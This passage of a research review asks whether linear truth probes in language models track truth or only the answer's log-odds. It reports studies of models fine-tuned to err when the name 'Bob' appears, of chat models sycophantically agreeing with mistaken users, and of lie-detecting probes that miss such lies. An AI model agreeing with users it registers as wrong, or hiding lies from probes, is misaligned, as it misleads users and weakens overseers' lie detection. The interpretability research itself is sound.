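If there is no signal, the probe fails too. But a failed probe doesn't prove that the model has no information about validity, because that information might be in a form that a linear probe can't detect.

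On the logic task, Qwen3-0.6B is mostly in the first situation, with a small amount of misalignment. *Bridging the Knowledge-Prediction Gap in LLMs on Multiple-Choice Questions* (2025) argues for the second. It identifies one subspace of the residual stream that indicates which option is probably correct and another that indicates which option the model will choose. Across eight benchmarks, the less aligned these subspaces were, the further the model's answers fell behind a probe's. Changing the coordinates in the second subspace to match those in the first improved the answers. However, a preference for one option, such as "A", could also make a model's choices diverge from what it represents as correct, so measuring how much of the gap is misalignment still requires a comparison with output probabilities corrected for that preference.

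### Mazes without plausibility cues

Villuri and colleagues designed another task to remove the plausibility cue. The prompt describes an ant that starts at the origin of a grid and moves a few units left, right, up or down at a time. The model has to say whether a proposed final position is correct. The wrong positions are the right answers to other prompts, so true and false positions can't be told apart without the moves. A probe given only the proposed position had an AUROC of 0.500.

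Qwen3-0.6B again answered YES every time. On paths of four to six moves, the log-odds had an AUROC of 0.538 and the probe 0.581, both only slightly above chance. On paths of two or three moves, the log-odds had an AUROC of 0.587 and the probe 0.704.

The gap of 0.118 on the short paths is larger than the gap on the logic task, and neither a threshold offset nor the plausibility of the proposed position can explain it. It is the best evidence in these experiments that a probe can detect more than the log-odds reflect. But the signal is weak and the model is very small. In a 1.7-billion-parameter model, the log-odds reached 0.799 on the maze task, and a fitted threshold raised accuracy from 52.5% to 70.9%. Without a probe result for that model, we can't tell whether the gap is smaller there.

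A natural explanation is that the model computes the verdict partway through its layers and later layers transfer it to the answer imperfectly. In the 0.6B model, the signal on the maze task peaked at layer 18, as it did on the logic task. This explanation would refute the literal log-odds claim but fit the upstream claim, because the later layers would still convert the verdict into a preference for YES.

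### How much of the earlier gap is an offset?

Threshold offsets are common enough to affect many comparisons between probes and answers. *RBCorr* (2026) reports a moderate bias towards "No" on yes-or-no datasets in every model it tested, and the bias was usually smaller in larger models. *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) finds that some current instruction-tuned and reasoning models are strongly biased towards "Yes" and others towards "No". Villuri and colleagues also found that the offset can depend on the prompt. Across 90 combinations of model, wording, answer words and option order, accuracy fell as the offset grew (rank correlation −0.93), while the AUROC of the log-odds changed much less.

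An offset could therefore account for much of the 20-point gap that Liu and colleagues found for GPT-J on CREAK, since they measured accuracy. It can't account for the gap that Gekhman and colleagues found, because K compares answers to the same question. If we subtract 3 from all the log-odds in the Volvo example, the model's verdicts on "Volvo" and "BMW" change from "correct" to "incorrect", but the answers stay in the same order, so K is still 0.625.

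K is also unaffected by an offset that varies between questions, but such an offset can change an AUROC over the whole dataset. Suppose one question has log-odds of 5 for its correct answer and 4 for its incorrect one, and another has 1 and 0. K is 1 for both questions. But if we pool the answers, the incorrect answer with 4 ranks above the correct answer with 1, and the AUROC is only 0.75. So part of the gap in Villuri and colleagues' logic task might come from offsets that differ between sets of premises. Comparing each valid conclusion only with its own invalid counterpart would show how much of the gap comes from these offsets.

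An offset could lower K only by creating ties. A tie counts as a failure in K, and rounding may give two answers the same score if most probabilities are close to 1. The Volvo example contains one such tie, between "Volvo Buses" and "BMW Group". Ranking by unrounded log-odds would avoid this problem.

Differences in difficulty between questions can make probes look better than they are, and Gekhman and colleagues' design also excludes these. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) studied models that pass their state through the same layers repeatedly, and tested whether hidden states predict that an answer will be correct before the model gives it. Adding hidden states to the output log-probabilities raised the AUROC by 0.153, but by only about 0.05 once the baseline included features of the question such as prompt length and proof depth. But on 73 held-out pairs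 of correct and incorrect answers, the probe scored the correct answer higher 74% of the time, compared with 52% for the log-probabilities and question features. The estimate is imprecise because the pairs come from only 43 questions, but it suggests that difficulty doesn't explain everything the probe detects.

### Other explanations for the within-question gap

The choice of answer letters may have weakened P(True). When Villuri and colleagues asked models to reply "B" for a valid conclusion and "A" for an invalid one, the log-odds of larger models could reverse. With one order of the options, Qwen3-4B had an AUROC of 0.03, so it ranked nearly every pair backwards. The model still distinguished valid from invalid conclusions internally, but it matched them to the wrong letters. Gekhman and colleagues used the more natural assignment, with "A" for correct, and P(True) was their best external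 function in every case, so a general reversal is unlikely. A weaker form of this problem could still have widened the gap between the probe and P(True). Repeating their experiment with "True" and "False" as the answers would test this.

Their definition also requires the probe to beat every possible external function, but they tried only three. Srey, Lucas and colleagues (2026), in *Truth in Contrast*, show how much the choice can matter. On true and false statements in English, the raw probability of "True" had an AUROC of 0.618. Comparing it with the probability of "False", which gives the same ranking as the log-odds, raised the AUROC to 0.744. Another external score reached 0.778 without asking for a verdict at all:

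evidence = log P(statement | introduced as factual) − log P(statement | introduced as non-factual)

The score is high if the model assigns the statement's words a higher probability when the statement is introduced as factual than when it is introduced as non-factual. The latent-variable view predicts such a difference. But the score improved only slightly on the log-odds, and across eight languages its average AUROC was slightly lower, 0.689 compared with 0.694. The result shows that even a model's outputs can carry information about truth in more than one form. Gekhman and colleagues did not test this kind of score, so they may have overestimated how much knowledge is hidden.

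The probe also had the advantage of training on 2,000 labeled questions about the same four relations as the test questions, while P(True) used a prompt without such training. A probe could learn, for instance, what correct answers about record labels usually look like. Gekhman and colleagues reduced this risk by using wrong answers that the model itself had produced, which are harder to recognize as wrong than invented ones. But the fine-tuning result from Liu and colleagues shows that a fairer comparison would also train the model's own verdicts on the same examples and measure K again.

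The two scores based on generation can have unequal offsets because the candidate answers use different words. In *On the Tip of the Tongue*, Ruscio and Thompson (2026) split the difference between the logits of a correct answer and its strongest rival into a baseline, which favors some words in any context and is linked to how common they are, and a part that depends on the question. In Llama, Qwen and Mistral models with up to 8 billion parameters, they could often decode the correct first word from earlier layers when the model chose another. Removing the direction associated with word frequency changed some choices but rarely recovered the correct answer, so even offsets that differ between words don't seem to explain most of these failures. P(True) isn't affected by this kind of offset, because it always compares the same two letters.

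Even with these reservations, a misaligned readout may still explain part of the gap that Gekhman and colleagues found. The 14% gap for Llama seems easier to explain by differences in prompting and training than the 57% gap for Gemma.

### Equal accuracy does not make two signals the same

On the logic task, the probe and Qwen3-4B's answer log-odds have almost the same AUROC. We would expect this if they measured the same variable, but two different variables could also separate the statements equally well. To tell these possibilities apart, we can check whether the probe and the log-odds misclassify the same statements.

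Villuri and colleagues report that Qwen3-4B answered 82 of 1,200 trials incorrectly and that the probe was right on 63.4% of those, or 52. If the probe had reproduced the model's answers, it would have been wrong on all 82. Its overall accuracy of 95.0% implies about 60 errors, so it shared about 30 errors with the model and made another 30 where the model was right. If the errors were unrelated, we would expect only about four shared ones. The probe's judgments therefore overlap heavily with the model's answers but are not identical to them.

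This still doesn't show that the model has two variables. Two noisy measurements of the same variable would also disagree on borderline cases, where a small difference can change the verdict. A better test would measure the correlation between probe scores and log-odds separately for true statements and for false ones. A high correlation within each group would suggest a common source. If there were no correlation, the two scores could have little in common beyond separating true statements from false ones.

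Rewording the statements can also affect probes and the model's own answers differently. When Haller and colleagues made the wording less familiar, the answers of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct deteriorated faster (slope −0.64) than a linear probe (−0.43). A nonlinear probe deteriorated much faster in the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 than in smaller ones, while the model's answers became slightly more robust with size. This is hard to explain if both methods measure the same number. But the study retrained only the probes for each kind of rewording, so the slopes partly reflect how the two methods were set up.

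## Whether the direction controls the answer, and what happens when the answer is false

Comparing a probe's scores with a model's answers can't show whether the model uses the signal the probe reads. To test this, researchers change the model's state and check whether its answer changes. They can also study models that answer falsely, because a truth direction and an answer direction should then give different results.

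### Copying states from a true statement into a false one

Marks and Tegmark used activation patching to find which hidden states in LLaMA-2-13B affect whether it labels a statement true or false. Their prompt contained two statements labeled "TRUE" and "FALSE", then "The city of Chicago is in Canada. This statement is:". A second version replaced "Chicago" with "Toronto", which makes the last statement true. They ran the model on the Toronto version and saved the residual stream at every position and layer. Then they ran the Chicago version many times, each time replacing one state with the saved state from the same position and layer, and measured log P(TRUE) − log P(FALSE).

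The states that made a large difference were in three places:

- At the city's name, the states probably represent the city itself, so the replacement gives later layers Toronto to work with instead of Chicago.
- At the last word of the statement and the full stop, the states contain information about the whole statement. Marks and Tegmark suggest that they represent its truth, and took their truth directions from here.
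- At the end of the prompt, where the model predicts its answer, the states already decode to "true", "True" and "TRUE" when the output layer is applied to them directly.

The effect at the end of the prompt is the least informative. *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* (2026), which studies written reasoning rather than truth probes, points out that the state just before a word must contain whatever later layers need to produce that word. Swapping that state should therefore change the word. In the paper's experiment, swaps strongly affected which answer the model mentioned next, but its eventual answer changed in only 0.5% of cases, compared with 0.3% without a swap.

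The effect at the full stop is more interesting because the model hasn't yet reached "This statement is:". But copying a whole state transfers everything that differs between the two statements, including how strongly the model associates each city with Canada. And in LLaMA-2-70B, the full stop mattered for statements about cities but not for Spanish translations.

### Adding only the truth direction

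Marks and Tegmark then changed the end-of-statement states only along a probe's direction. They found the directions using bare statements, for example about cities, and tested them on statements about Spanish translations in a prompt that asked for a verdict. They added the direction to false statements and subtracted it from true ones. Each step was just large enough to move the average false statement to the average true statement's probe score.

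To measure the effect, they used the normalized indirect effect (NIE). Let D be the average of P(TRUE) − P(FALSE). For false statements,

NIE = (D for false statements after the change − D for false statements) / (D for true statements − D for false statements)

An NIE of 0 means the change had no effect on this score. An NIE of 1 means the model now calls false statements "TRUE" as confidently as it does true ones. Suppose D is 0.6 for true statements and −0.4 for false ones. If adding the direction raises D for false statements to 0.45, the NIE is 0.85/1.0 = 0.85. The formula for turning true statements into false ones works the same way in reverse.

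| Training data and method | 13B: false to true | 13B: true to false | 70B: false to true | 70B: true to false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cities and negations, mass-mean | 0.85 | 0.97 | 0.81 | 0.95 |
| Cities and negations, logistic regression | 0.33 | 0.52 | 0.61 | 1.00 |
| Cities and negations, CCS | 0.31 | 0.73 | 0.55 | 0.96 |
| Probable text, mass-mean | 0.70 | 0.54 | 0.68 | 0.27 |
| Probable text, logistic regression | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.18 | 0.46 |

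In LLaMA-2-13B, the mass-mean direction had a much larger effect than the logistic regression direction, although the two probes classified the Spanish statements about equally well. Marks and Tegmark conclude that mass-mean directions are more causally involved in the model's outputs.

Part of the mass-mean probe's advantage may come from the size of its step. Let δ be the difference between the mean true and mean false states, and let w be a probe's direction with length 1. The step that satisfies the scoring rule is (w · δ)w, and its length is the length of δ times the cosine between w and δ. The mass-mean probe points along δ, so its step is all of δ. If logistic regression finds a direction with a cosine of 0.4 to δ, its step is 0.4 times as long. The comparison therefore can't separate the effect of a better direction from the effect of a larger step. In LLaMA-2-70B, though, logistic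 regression was fully effective at making the model treat true statements as false.

The results for the direction found from probable text are harder to explain. It was a poor guide to truth where truth and probability diverge, yet its mass-mean version moved the verdict most of the way from "FALSE" to "TRUE" in both models. Marks and Tegmark offer the strong correlation between truth and probability in the Spanish statements as an explanation. Negated statements would test this. Adding a truth direction to the false statement "The Spanish word 'carne' does not mean 'meat'" should move the verdict towards "TRUE", while adding a direction for word association should, if anything, move it further towards "FALSE".

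Even a strong effect doesn't show that the model normally works this way. *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) warns that an intervention can produce the expected answer through later computation that doesn't occur when the model gives the same answer without intervention. This could well happen when researchers add a large vector to several states at once.

### Effects on words other than "TRUE" and "FALSE"

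The larger problem is that a high NIE fits both views, because the NIE measures only P(TRUE) − P(FALSE). On the log-odds view, the direction should affect this difference because later layers turn it into a preference between the two words. On the latent-variable view, the direction should also affect it, because a model that estimates truth should use its estimate when asked whether a statement is true.

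The experiment is evidence against the idea that the model ignores the direction. It is also some evidence against the claim that verdict directions appear only when the model is asked for a verdict, since directions found from statements without any question changed the verdicts on quite different statements. But the direction for probable text also changed verdicts, and there is less reason to think it represents a verdict.

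Researchers need to measure an intervention's effect on other words to tell the two views apart. *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (2025) partly does this by comparing the change in the log-probability of correct-answer tokens with the change for random tokens. If an intervention raises the log-probability of the correct answer by 0.6 and that of random tokens by 0.1, its specific effect is 0.5. This guards against mistaking a general disturbance of the output for an effect on truth. But it can't separate the views if the correct answers are words such as "True", because the log-odds view also predicts a specific effect on those words.

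A more decisive test would measure the effect on later claims. For example, researchers could add the truth direction after a false statement about France, then check the probability of "Berlin" as the capital of Germany. If the direction represents a latent truth variable, that probability should rise because the earlier text now seems more reliable to the model, whereas it should change little if the direction affects only verdicts. Ravfogel and colleagues did roughly this when they raised the probability of the correct language in Llama-3-8B, but they tested only one kind of fact.

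Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) ran a broader test on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*. They paired the correct answer to each of 1,024 factual questions with a wrong answer of the same type, such as another person's name. Then they shifted the model's states at layer 15 and measured the change in log P(correct answer) − log P(wrong answer). Directions specific to one dataset raised this difference by 0.05 on average, while the direction extracted from all the datasets together lowered it by 0.07.

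The positive effect slightly supports the latent-variable view, since the answers were names and other facts rather than verdicts. But a change of 0.05 multiplies the odds by only about 1.05, and the effective directions made the wrong answers less probable while leaving the probability of the correct ones unchanged. The negative effect of the general direction counts against the view that it is a truth variable the model uses throughout. Ying and colleagues suggest that this direction mixes factual truth with agreement with users, and the direction for such agreement lowered the difference even more.

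### Models that make mistakes for Bob

Cases where the model answers falsely could distinguish the two views without any intervention. Burns and colleagues tried to produce such cases with misleading prompts, but the prompts made only one of six models much less accurate. In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from “Quirky” Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues instead fine-tuned models to answer correctly when the name "Alice" appeared in the prompt and to make systematic errors when "Bob" appeared.

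Bob's errors follow a rule for each dataset. In addition problems, he adds one to the first digit of the correct sum, so he accepts 31 + 42 = 83 and rejects 73. When judging whether one sentence contradicts another, he looks only for words such as "not" and "never". So his answers are not just the correct answers reversed. Mallen and colleagues fine-tuned eight models, with 410 million to 12 billion parameters, separately on each of 12 datasets. Six were Pythia models, and the other two were Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B.

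Linear probes were trained on Alice's prompts, where the truth and the model's answer coincide, and scored on those of Bob's questions where the two differ. An AUROC near 1 on these questions means that a probe follows the truth, and an AUROC near 0 means that it follows the model's answer. The probes usually followed the truth in the middle layers but sometimes followed the answer in later layers.

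To summarize performance on all of Bob's questions, Mallen and colleagues calculated

gap recovered = (AUROC − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

The ceiling is the AUROC of a probe trained on correct labels in Alice's prompts. The floor is the AUROC of a probe trained on Bob's answers in Bob's prompts, measured against the truth. Both probes use the last layer. The ceiling averaged 0.89 and the floor 0.53. The best method, logistic regression on contrast pairs, recovered 89% of the gap, for an AUROC of about 0.85.

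| Method | Gap recovered on Bob's questions | Gap recovered when trained on easy questions and tested on hard ones |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression on contrast pairs | 89% | 75% |
| Logistic regression | 81% | 68% |
| Mass-mean probe | 76% | 69% |
| CCS | 66% | 54% |

These figures depend on choosing a suitable layer. Mallen and colleagues chose the earliest layer where a probe's advantage over chance on Alice's prompts was at least 95% of its best value. The rule doesn't use Bob's prompts, so a researcher could apply it without knowing when the model errs.

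The truth can still be read from the later layers, even where a probe trained on Alice's prompts follows Bob's answers, as in the invented example with four coordinates. A new probe trained on correct labels in Bob's prompts reached an AUROC of 0.862 on hard questions at the last layer, compared with 0.867 in Alice's prompts.

The middle-layer results are strong evidence against a log-odds view in which the probe's direction always represents the answer the model is about to give. The view could be revised to say that the middle layers form a provisional answer, which later layers change if Bob is present. But that provisional answer would not determine the final one, since the model can use it for Alice and override it for Bob, and it would be hard to distinguish from an internal estimate of truth.

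The direction may also represent an estimate of what Alice would answer. Fine-tuning taught the models two sets of answers, and probes trained on Bob's answers likewise did not track the models' output when tested on Alice's prompts. This suggests that the models represent Bob's answer even when Alice is present, much as the small arithmetic transformers of Joshi and colleagues computed both a true and a false answer before selecting one. To these models, the correct answer may therefore be just one of two answers they learned to produce.

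Mallen and colleagues also intervened on the directions by reflecting each state about its mean along the probe's direction, so a state 2 units above the mean ended up 2 units below it. Mass-mean directions affected the models' answers much more than directions from logistic regression, but the effects were relatively small in the middle layers, where mass-mean probes followed the truth best. Mallen and colleagues think the altered states may have been too unlike natural ones for later layers to process well. Until someone settles this, there is weaker evidence that the model uses the direction in the layers where it best tracks truth.

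### Models that agree with a mistaken user

Chat models also give false answers without special fine-tuning, for example when they agree with a user who is wrong (sycophancy). Pandey tested twelve open models, with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters, to see whether they detect the user's error when they agree.

The prompts state an answer to a trivia question and ask "Am I correct?" Pandey measured how much the output of each attention head, one of the parallel units in an attention block, differed between prompts with a wrong answer and prompts with a right one, and ranked the heads by this difference. Pandey also ranked the heads the same way on true-or-false questions. In Gemma-2-2B, the two rankings shared 13 of their top 15 heads, compared with about one expected by chance. Across the twelve models, they shared between 40% and 87% of their top heads.

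Silencing these 13 heads in Gemma-2-2B raised how often it agreed with mistaken users from 28% to 81%, while its accuracy on factual statements barely changed, from 69% to 70%. Pandey concludes that the heads control deference rather than knowledge. The accuracy result means that the model didn't need the heads to judge isolated statements. They may duplicate a signal that other parts of the model supply, or they may mainly affect the reply to a user.

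The effect of silencing the heads also varies between models. In Qwen3-8B, silencing them lowered agreement by 61 percentage points instead of raising it. Accuracy on factual statements stayed at 50%, the same as guessing, so we can't tell from this model whether the heads are necessary for knowledge. In Llama-3.1-70B, replacing the outputs of the shared heads with their averages had no clear effect, which Pandey attributes to other heads that carry the same information.

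Removing a direction from the residual stream worked more consistently in the larger models. Pandey took the average state at the last token of the prompt when the user was wrong, and again when the user was right, and removed each state's component along the difference between these averages. Agreement with mistaken users rose from 10.5% to 100% in Gemma-2-27B and by 27 percentage points in Llama-3.3-70B. The direction clearly helps these models to disagree, but agreement is a choice between words like "Yes" and "No", so both the log-odds view and the latent-variable view predict this result, as they do for the NIE.

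### Does the model register the error when it agrees?

Pandey's main claim is that models register a user's error and agree anyway. That claim needs evidence from the cases in which they agree, but the direction averages over all prompts with a wrong answer. Gemma-2-2B disagreed with most mistaken users, so its direction could largely reflect an upcoming "No". Pandey's logit-lens results have a similar limitation, because a difference between cases where the model corrects the user and cases where it agrees doesn't show that it registered the error when it agreed.

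Qwen3-8B provides better evidence because it agreed with mistaken users in every case that Pandey measured, so a difference in its final answers can't explain what a probe finds. Pandey trained a probe on the model's states to distinguish wrong users from right ones. The same probe separated false factual statements from true ones with an AUROC of 0.85. The model therefore represented whether a user was right in a form similar to whether a statement was true, even though it agreed with the user either way.

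This still doesn't refute the log-odds view. Qwen3-8B could be agreeing every time because of a threshold offset, which was mostly why Qwen3-0.6B always answered YES on the logic task. Qwen3-8B's log-odds could still be higher when the user is right than when the user is wrong. Comparing the probe with the log-odds on the same prompts would show whether the probe had found anything more.

Further training changed the models' behavior much more than the probe results. Pandey trained Mistral-7B to prefer correcting mistaken users and agreeing with correct ones, and its rate of agreement with mistaken users fell from 28% to 2%. A probe trained on sycophancy prompts separated false from true statements about as well as before (AUROC 0.836, down from 0.844). Pandey takes this as a sign that such training changes how the model uses the error signal but leaves the signal in place. The AUROC alone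 can't establish this, because it could stay the same even if the signal weakened everywhere.

### Lies that truth probes miss

The results of Ying and colleagues seem to support the opposite conclusion. Their probes for ordinary kinds of truth, trained on Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, had an AUROC of only about 0.55 on two sets of lies.

The sycophantic lies come from multiple-choice questions in science and mathematics. Ying and colleagues first asked each question without context and took the model's answer as its true belief. They then added a biography of a user who had expertise in the subject and proposed an answer. If the model changed its answer to match the user's, they labeled the new answer a lie. They paired each lie with a case with the same biography and question, but where the user preferred a different answer and the model kept its original one.

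This label marks a change of answer, which may not be a lie. If someone with a doctorate in mathematics rejects your answer to a hard question, you have a reason to change your mind. A model that updates its estimate of the truth in the same way would represent its new answer as true, and a truth probe should then not flag it. The original answer could also have been wrong. The experiment shows that the probes don't detect these changes of answer, but it can't show how many of the new answers the model represents as false.

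Ying and colleagues built the other set, which they call expectation-inverted, by putting a request to "Pretend you're a dishonest person" before statements from Azaria and Mitchell's dataset. The user expects false statements, so the researchers labeled the true statements as lies and the false ones as honest. A probe that followed literal truth perfectly would have an AUROC of 0 on these labels, and one that followed the user's expectations perfectly would have an AUROC of 1.

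An AUROC of 0.55 on these labels corresponds to 0.45 against literal truth, so the probes did badly by either standard. This weakens the latent-variable view more than the failure on sycophancy does, because the statements are simple and their truth is known. If the model kept a stable estimate of truth along the probe's direction, the probe should still have separated true from false statements when the model was asked to play a dishonest person.

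A probe trained on all the datasets together performed well on both sets of lies, so the model's states contained the relevant information. But to perform well on the expectation-inverted set, the probe must rank false statements as more honest than true ones, so it can't be measuring literal truth there. It may combine truth with what the prompt asks for, as a detector of dishonesty should, but then it measures a different variable from the one in dispute.

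Ying and colleagues also found that probes for four other kinds of truth detect sycophantic lies less well after instruction tuning and other training that follows pretraining. In the base versions of Llama with 8 and 70 billion parameters, the probes had an AUROC of 0.74 on these lies, which is already well short of reliable detection. In the chat versions, the AUROC fell to 0.59 and 0.62. Ying and colleagues suggest that this training moves the representation of sycophantic lies away from that of other falsehoods, which might help explain why chat models are more sycophantic.

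### Whether the results on sycophancy conflict

Both papers use the word "sycophancy", but they trained and tested their probes on different things.

| | Pandey | Ying and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| States | Last token of the prompt, before the model answers | Average over the model's response |
| Sycophancy labels | The user is wrong, or the user is right | The model changed its answer, or kept it |
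| Questions | Trivia | Science and mathematics, with an expert user |
| Direction of transfer | From sycophancy prompts to factual statements | From ordinary truth to sycophantic lies |
| AUROC | 0.61 to 0.85 in four smaller models | About 0.55 in Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct |

Suppose a user claims that Sydney is the capital of Australia, and a model that had answered "Canberra" now agrees. Pandey's probe compares the model's state after the user's claim with its state after a correct claim. Ying and colleagues' probe compares the model's reply with a reply in which it kept its answer. The two sets of measurements are compatible, because the model could represent the user's claim as false and still write its reply in a state that doesn't resemble the one for an ordinary false statement.

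Another explanation, from Pandey, is that ordinary trained probes pick up features specific to each task, while differences between means capture what the tasks share. This might account for some of the failures. However, Pandey describes the probe that reached 0.83 in Gemma-2-2B as a logistic regression on the full state, which is the kind of probe that should pick up task-specific features under this explanation. The different labels and positions are a more convincing reason for the gap.

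The conflict is about interpretation. Pandey's results support the claim that several models distinguish wrong users from right ones before they answer. They don't establish that a model that agrees with a mistaken user represents its own reply as false, and Ying and colleagues' results make that unsafe to assume. Researchers could test this directly by taking only the cases in which a model agrees with a mistaken user about a fact it otherwise gets right, and applying the same truth probe to the user's claim and to the model's reply. Measuring the answer log-odds in those cases would also show whether the probe detects an error that the model's preference between "Yes" and "No" does not reflect.

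## Whether one direction serves all tasks, prompts and kinds of truth

If a model keeps a single estimate of truth, one probe should work on statements about cities, arithmetic and stories, whether or not the prompt asks if they are true. If probes instead find the log-odds of "True" versus "False", the same direction should work on any topic when the model is about to answer with one of those words, but the direction may be quite different elsewhere. If probes find only correlates of truth, each kind of statement may have its own direction.

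These predictions are loose, because a model could represent the same truth estimate along different directions at different layers or token positions. A change of direction therefore doesn't by itself refute the latent-variable view.

### Asking for a verdict

Poulis and colleagues tried four prompts, including the one that shifted the truth direction in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which put "Is the following correct?" before the statement and "Answer:" after it. In another, they asked whether the statement was "TRUE or FALSE", and in the other two, they asked whether the model was able to evaluate it. The directions from all four prompts were highly aligned with each other, but mostly not with the directions from statements without a prompt.

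Under the log-odds view, we would expect this agreement between prompts if "TRUE" and "Yes" share a direction. However, the literal answer to "Are you able to evaluate the following statement according to its truthfulness?" is "Yes" even when the statement is false. The model may have taken the question as asking whether the statement is true, but Poulis and colleagues didn't analyze its answers, so we can't tell whether its log-odds tracked truth under this prompt.

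The shift depends on the closing cue. Removing "Answer:" brought the direction back close to the one for bare statements, but replacing the cue's colon with a full stop made almost no difference.

In these models a token can't attend to later tokens, so the state at the statement's full stop is the same in the shortened prompt as in the full one, which adds "Answer:". Within a single run, the model therefore has one direction at the full stop, close to the bare-statement direction, and a different one a token or two later, where the answer would begin.

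The model has already read the question when it reaches the full stop. If the truth direction there served only to prepare the requested verdict, we would expect the question to change it, but it mostly doesn't. The direction at the answer position is a much better candidate for the answer log-odds. The full-stop direction could still be upstream of the answer, since attention could carry its signal to the answer position, where later layers write it along a new direction. The control doesn't show whether the signal at the full stop has any other use.

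The question itself also has some effect. When "Read the following sentence" or a nonsense phrase replaced it, the shift was smaller, and probes transferred between tasks about as well as they did on bare statements. With a real question, a probe trained on two-operation sums such as "(37 + 15) − 4 = 48" reached a mean AUROC of 0.96 on simple city statements, their negations and pairs joined by "and", but it transferred only weakly without one.

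So asking for a verdict seems to make models represent different kinds of true statement more similarly, as the log-odds view predicts for a position where the same word would answer all of them. But a probe trained on one-operation sums reached 0.96 on the same city statements without any question, which is good evidence for a shared direction that doesn't depend on asking for a verdict. In the two Gemma models, the questions mainly improved transfer from counting tasks rather than from sums.

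### Counting and arithmetic

Transfer has clear limits even within one subject. A model can judge "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in France: Paris, Marseille" by checking both cities, without counting. Probes for such statements were nearly perfect from the early to middle layers. With three cities, performance dropped and the direction appeared in later layers. On five-city lists, a probe trained on such lists reached an AUROC of 0.82, while one trained on two-city lists reached 0.57. Arithmetic directions also appeared in later layers than those for facts, and probes trained on two-operation sums stayed below an AUROC of 0.65 on sums with three operations.

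These failures may have more to do with the model's calculations than with how it represents truth. The false sums were wrong by at most 10, so to tell them from true ones, the model has to work out an almost exact result by the end of the statement. If it hasn't, none of the views predicts a truth direction.

Poulis and colleagues argue that the model's inability to evaluate five-city lists can't explain the transferred probe's failure on them, since a probe trained on those lists did fairly well, scoring 0.82. But a rough count might also produce that score. If a list has one German city, a model with only a rough count could reject a claim of four but not a claim of two. It could represent that rough mismatch along a different direction from the one that represents whether a statement is true. Measuring the model's answer log-odds on the same lists would show whether its answers distinguish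 true from false statements where the transferred probe does not. The harder statements are also longer, which Poulis and colleagues acknowledge as a possible confound.

### Five kinds of truth

Ying and colleagues varied the kind of truth instead of the difficulty. Their statements were true by definition ("A triangle has three sides"), by logic, empirically, within a work of fiction ("Peter Pan can fly"), or ethically, as in judgments of whether an action is wrong. In Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, every probe had an AUROC above 0.95 on its own kind of truth and transferred well to the other four. The probe for definitions, for example, reached 0.99 on empirical facts.

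The probe transfers to and from fiction. Since Peter Pan doesn't exist, a probe that works on statements about him can't be detecting strict correspondence with the real world. It could be detecting agreement with what texts say, which is how Ravfogel and colleagues describe the truth that pretrained models encode.

For every kind except ethical truth, the claim appeared as the model's reply to "Please tell me a fact", so the prompt did not ask whether the claim was true. This is evidence against the idea that truth directions appear only when a prompt asks for that judgment. However, the request also makes true claims the expected reply, so a direction that tracks whether a reply is unexpected would separate true from false claims just as well. These probes performed near chance when the user asked for dishonest statements, which makes that possibility hard to dismiss.

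Those probes also failed on sycophantic lies, but a probe trained on all the datasets together did well on every one. Ying and colleagues conclude that a model may have a general direction even when probes fail to transfer, because the training data may not reveal it. They then repeatedly removed the joint probe's direction from the states and trained a new joint probe. The first direction's accuracy ranged from 0.85 on logical claims to 1.00 on replies about insider trading, and the next four directions also worked well across the datasets. After they removed the shared directions, probes trained on single datasets still worked on their own data but were near chance on the rest. They infer that the model has both general and specialized directions.

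### A shared direction or a sum of separate ones

A direction can work on every task without representing a single variable. Suppose the first coordinate of the model's state tracks whether factual claims are true, the second tracks whether sums are correct, and no single variable tracks both. The direction (1, 1) still separates true from false in both cases. Ying and colleagues suggest that their general directions may be combinations of this kind, which would explain why adding them to the model's state didn't improve its answers.

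Conversely, a signal shared by all tasks can be hard to find. In another invented model, one coordinate is +1 for true statements and −1 for false ones on every task. Each task also has its own coordinate, which is +3 or −3 on that task, depending on whether the statement is true, and varies randomly on all others with a standard deviation of 1. A mass-mean probe trained on a single task relies mostly on that task's own coordinate.

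| Training tasks | AUROC on a new task, with a shared signal | AUROC on a new task, without one |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.68 | 0.50 |
| 6 | 0.88 | 0.50 |
| 40 | 0.999 | 0.50 |

The shared signal adds up over the training tasks while the random parts partly cancel. So the informative test is how well a probe does on a task left out of training, and whether adding training tasks improves that result, because success on the training tasks can't distinguish the two cases.

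Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks*, ran a test of this kind with seven datasets of general knowledge, reading comprehension, biology and mathematics questions. Their probes predicted whether the model's own answer was correct. In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, probes trained on six datasets did much worse on the seventh than a probe trained on that dataset. Even the best weighted sum of the six separate probes did worse than that probe. However, a single probe trained on all seven datasets did only slightly worse than a separate probe for each, and about as well as the sum of the seven probes, as we would expect if the signals were mostly separate.

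Azizian and colleagues conclude that models have several "irreconcilable" geometries of truth. That is too strong as a claim about truth itself, because correctness also correlates with features such as question difficulty, which differ between mathematics and trivia. Their six tasks may also be too few to reveal a shared direction. In *On the Universal Truthfulness Hyperplane Inside LLMs* (2024), Ying and colleagues report that probes trained on one dataset lost about 25% accuracy on new ones, while probes trained on more than 40 datasets transferred robustly. This improvement favors a shared signal. Neither result tests the log-odds view directly, since open questions have no fixed pair of answer words.

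### What a low cosine between probes means

Azizian and colleagues also call most of their probes nearly orthogonal, meaning a cosine below 0.5. But the model's states have 3,584 dimensions, and two random directions in that many dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.02 in absolute value, so a cosine of 0.3 is substantial. The probes for the trivia datasets TriviaQA and Natural Questions, which transferred well to each other, had a cosine above 0.7.

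The ordinary cosine also counts differences in dimensions where the states barely vary. Ying and colleagues correct for this with the Mahalanobis cosine. For probe directions w_A and w_B, and the covariance matrix Σ of the test states, it is

(w_A · Σw_B) / √[(w_A · Σw_A)(w_B · Σw_B)]

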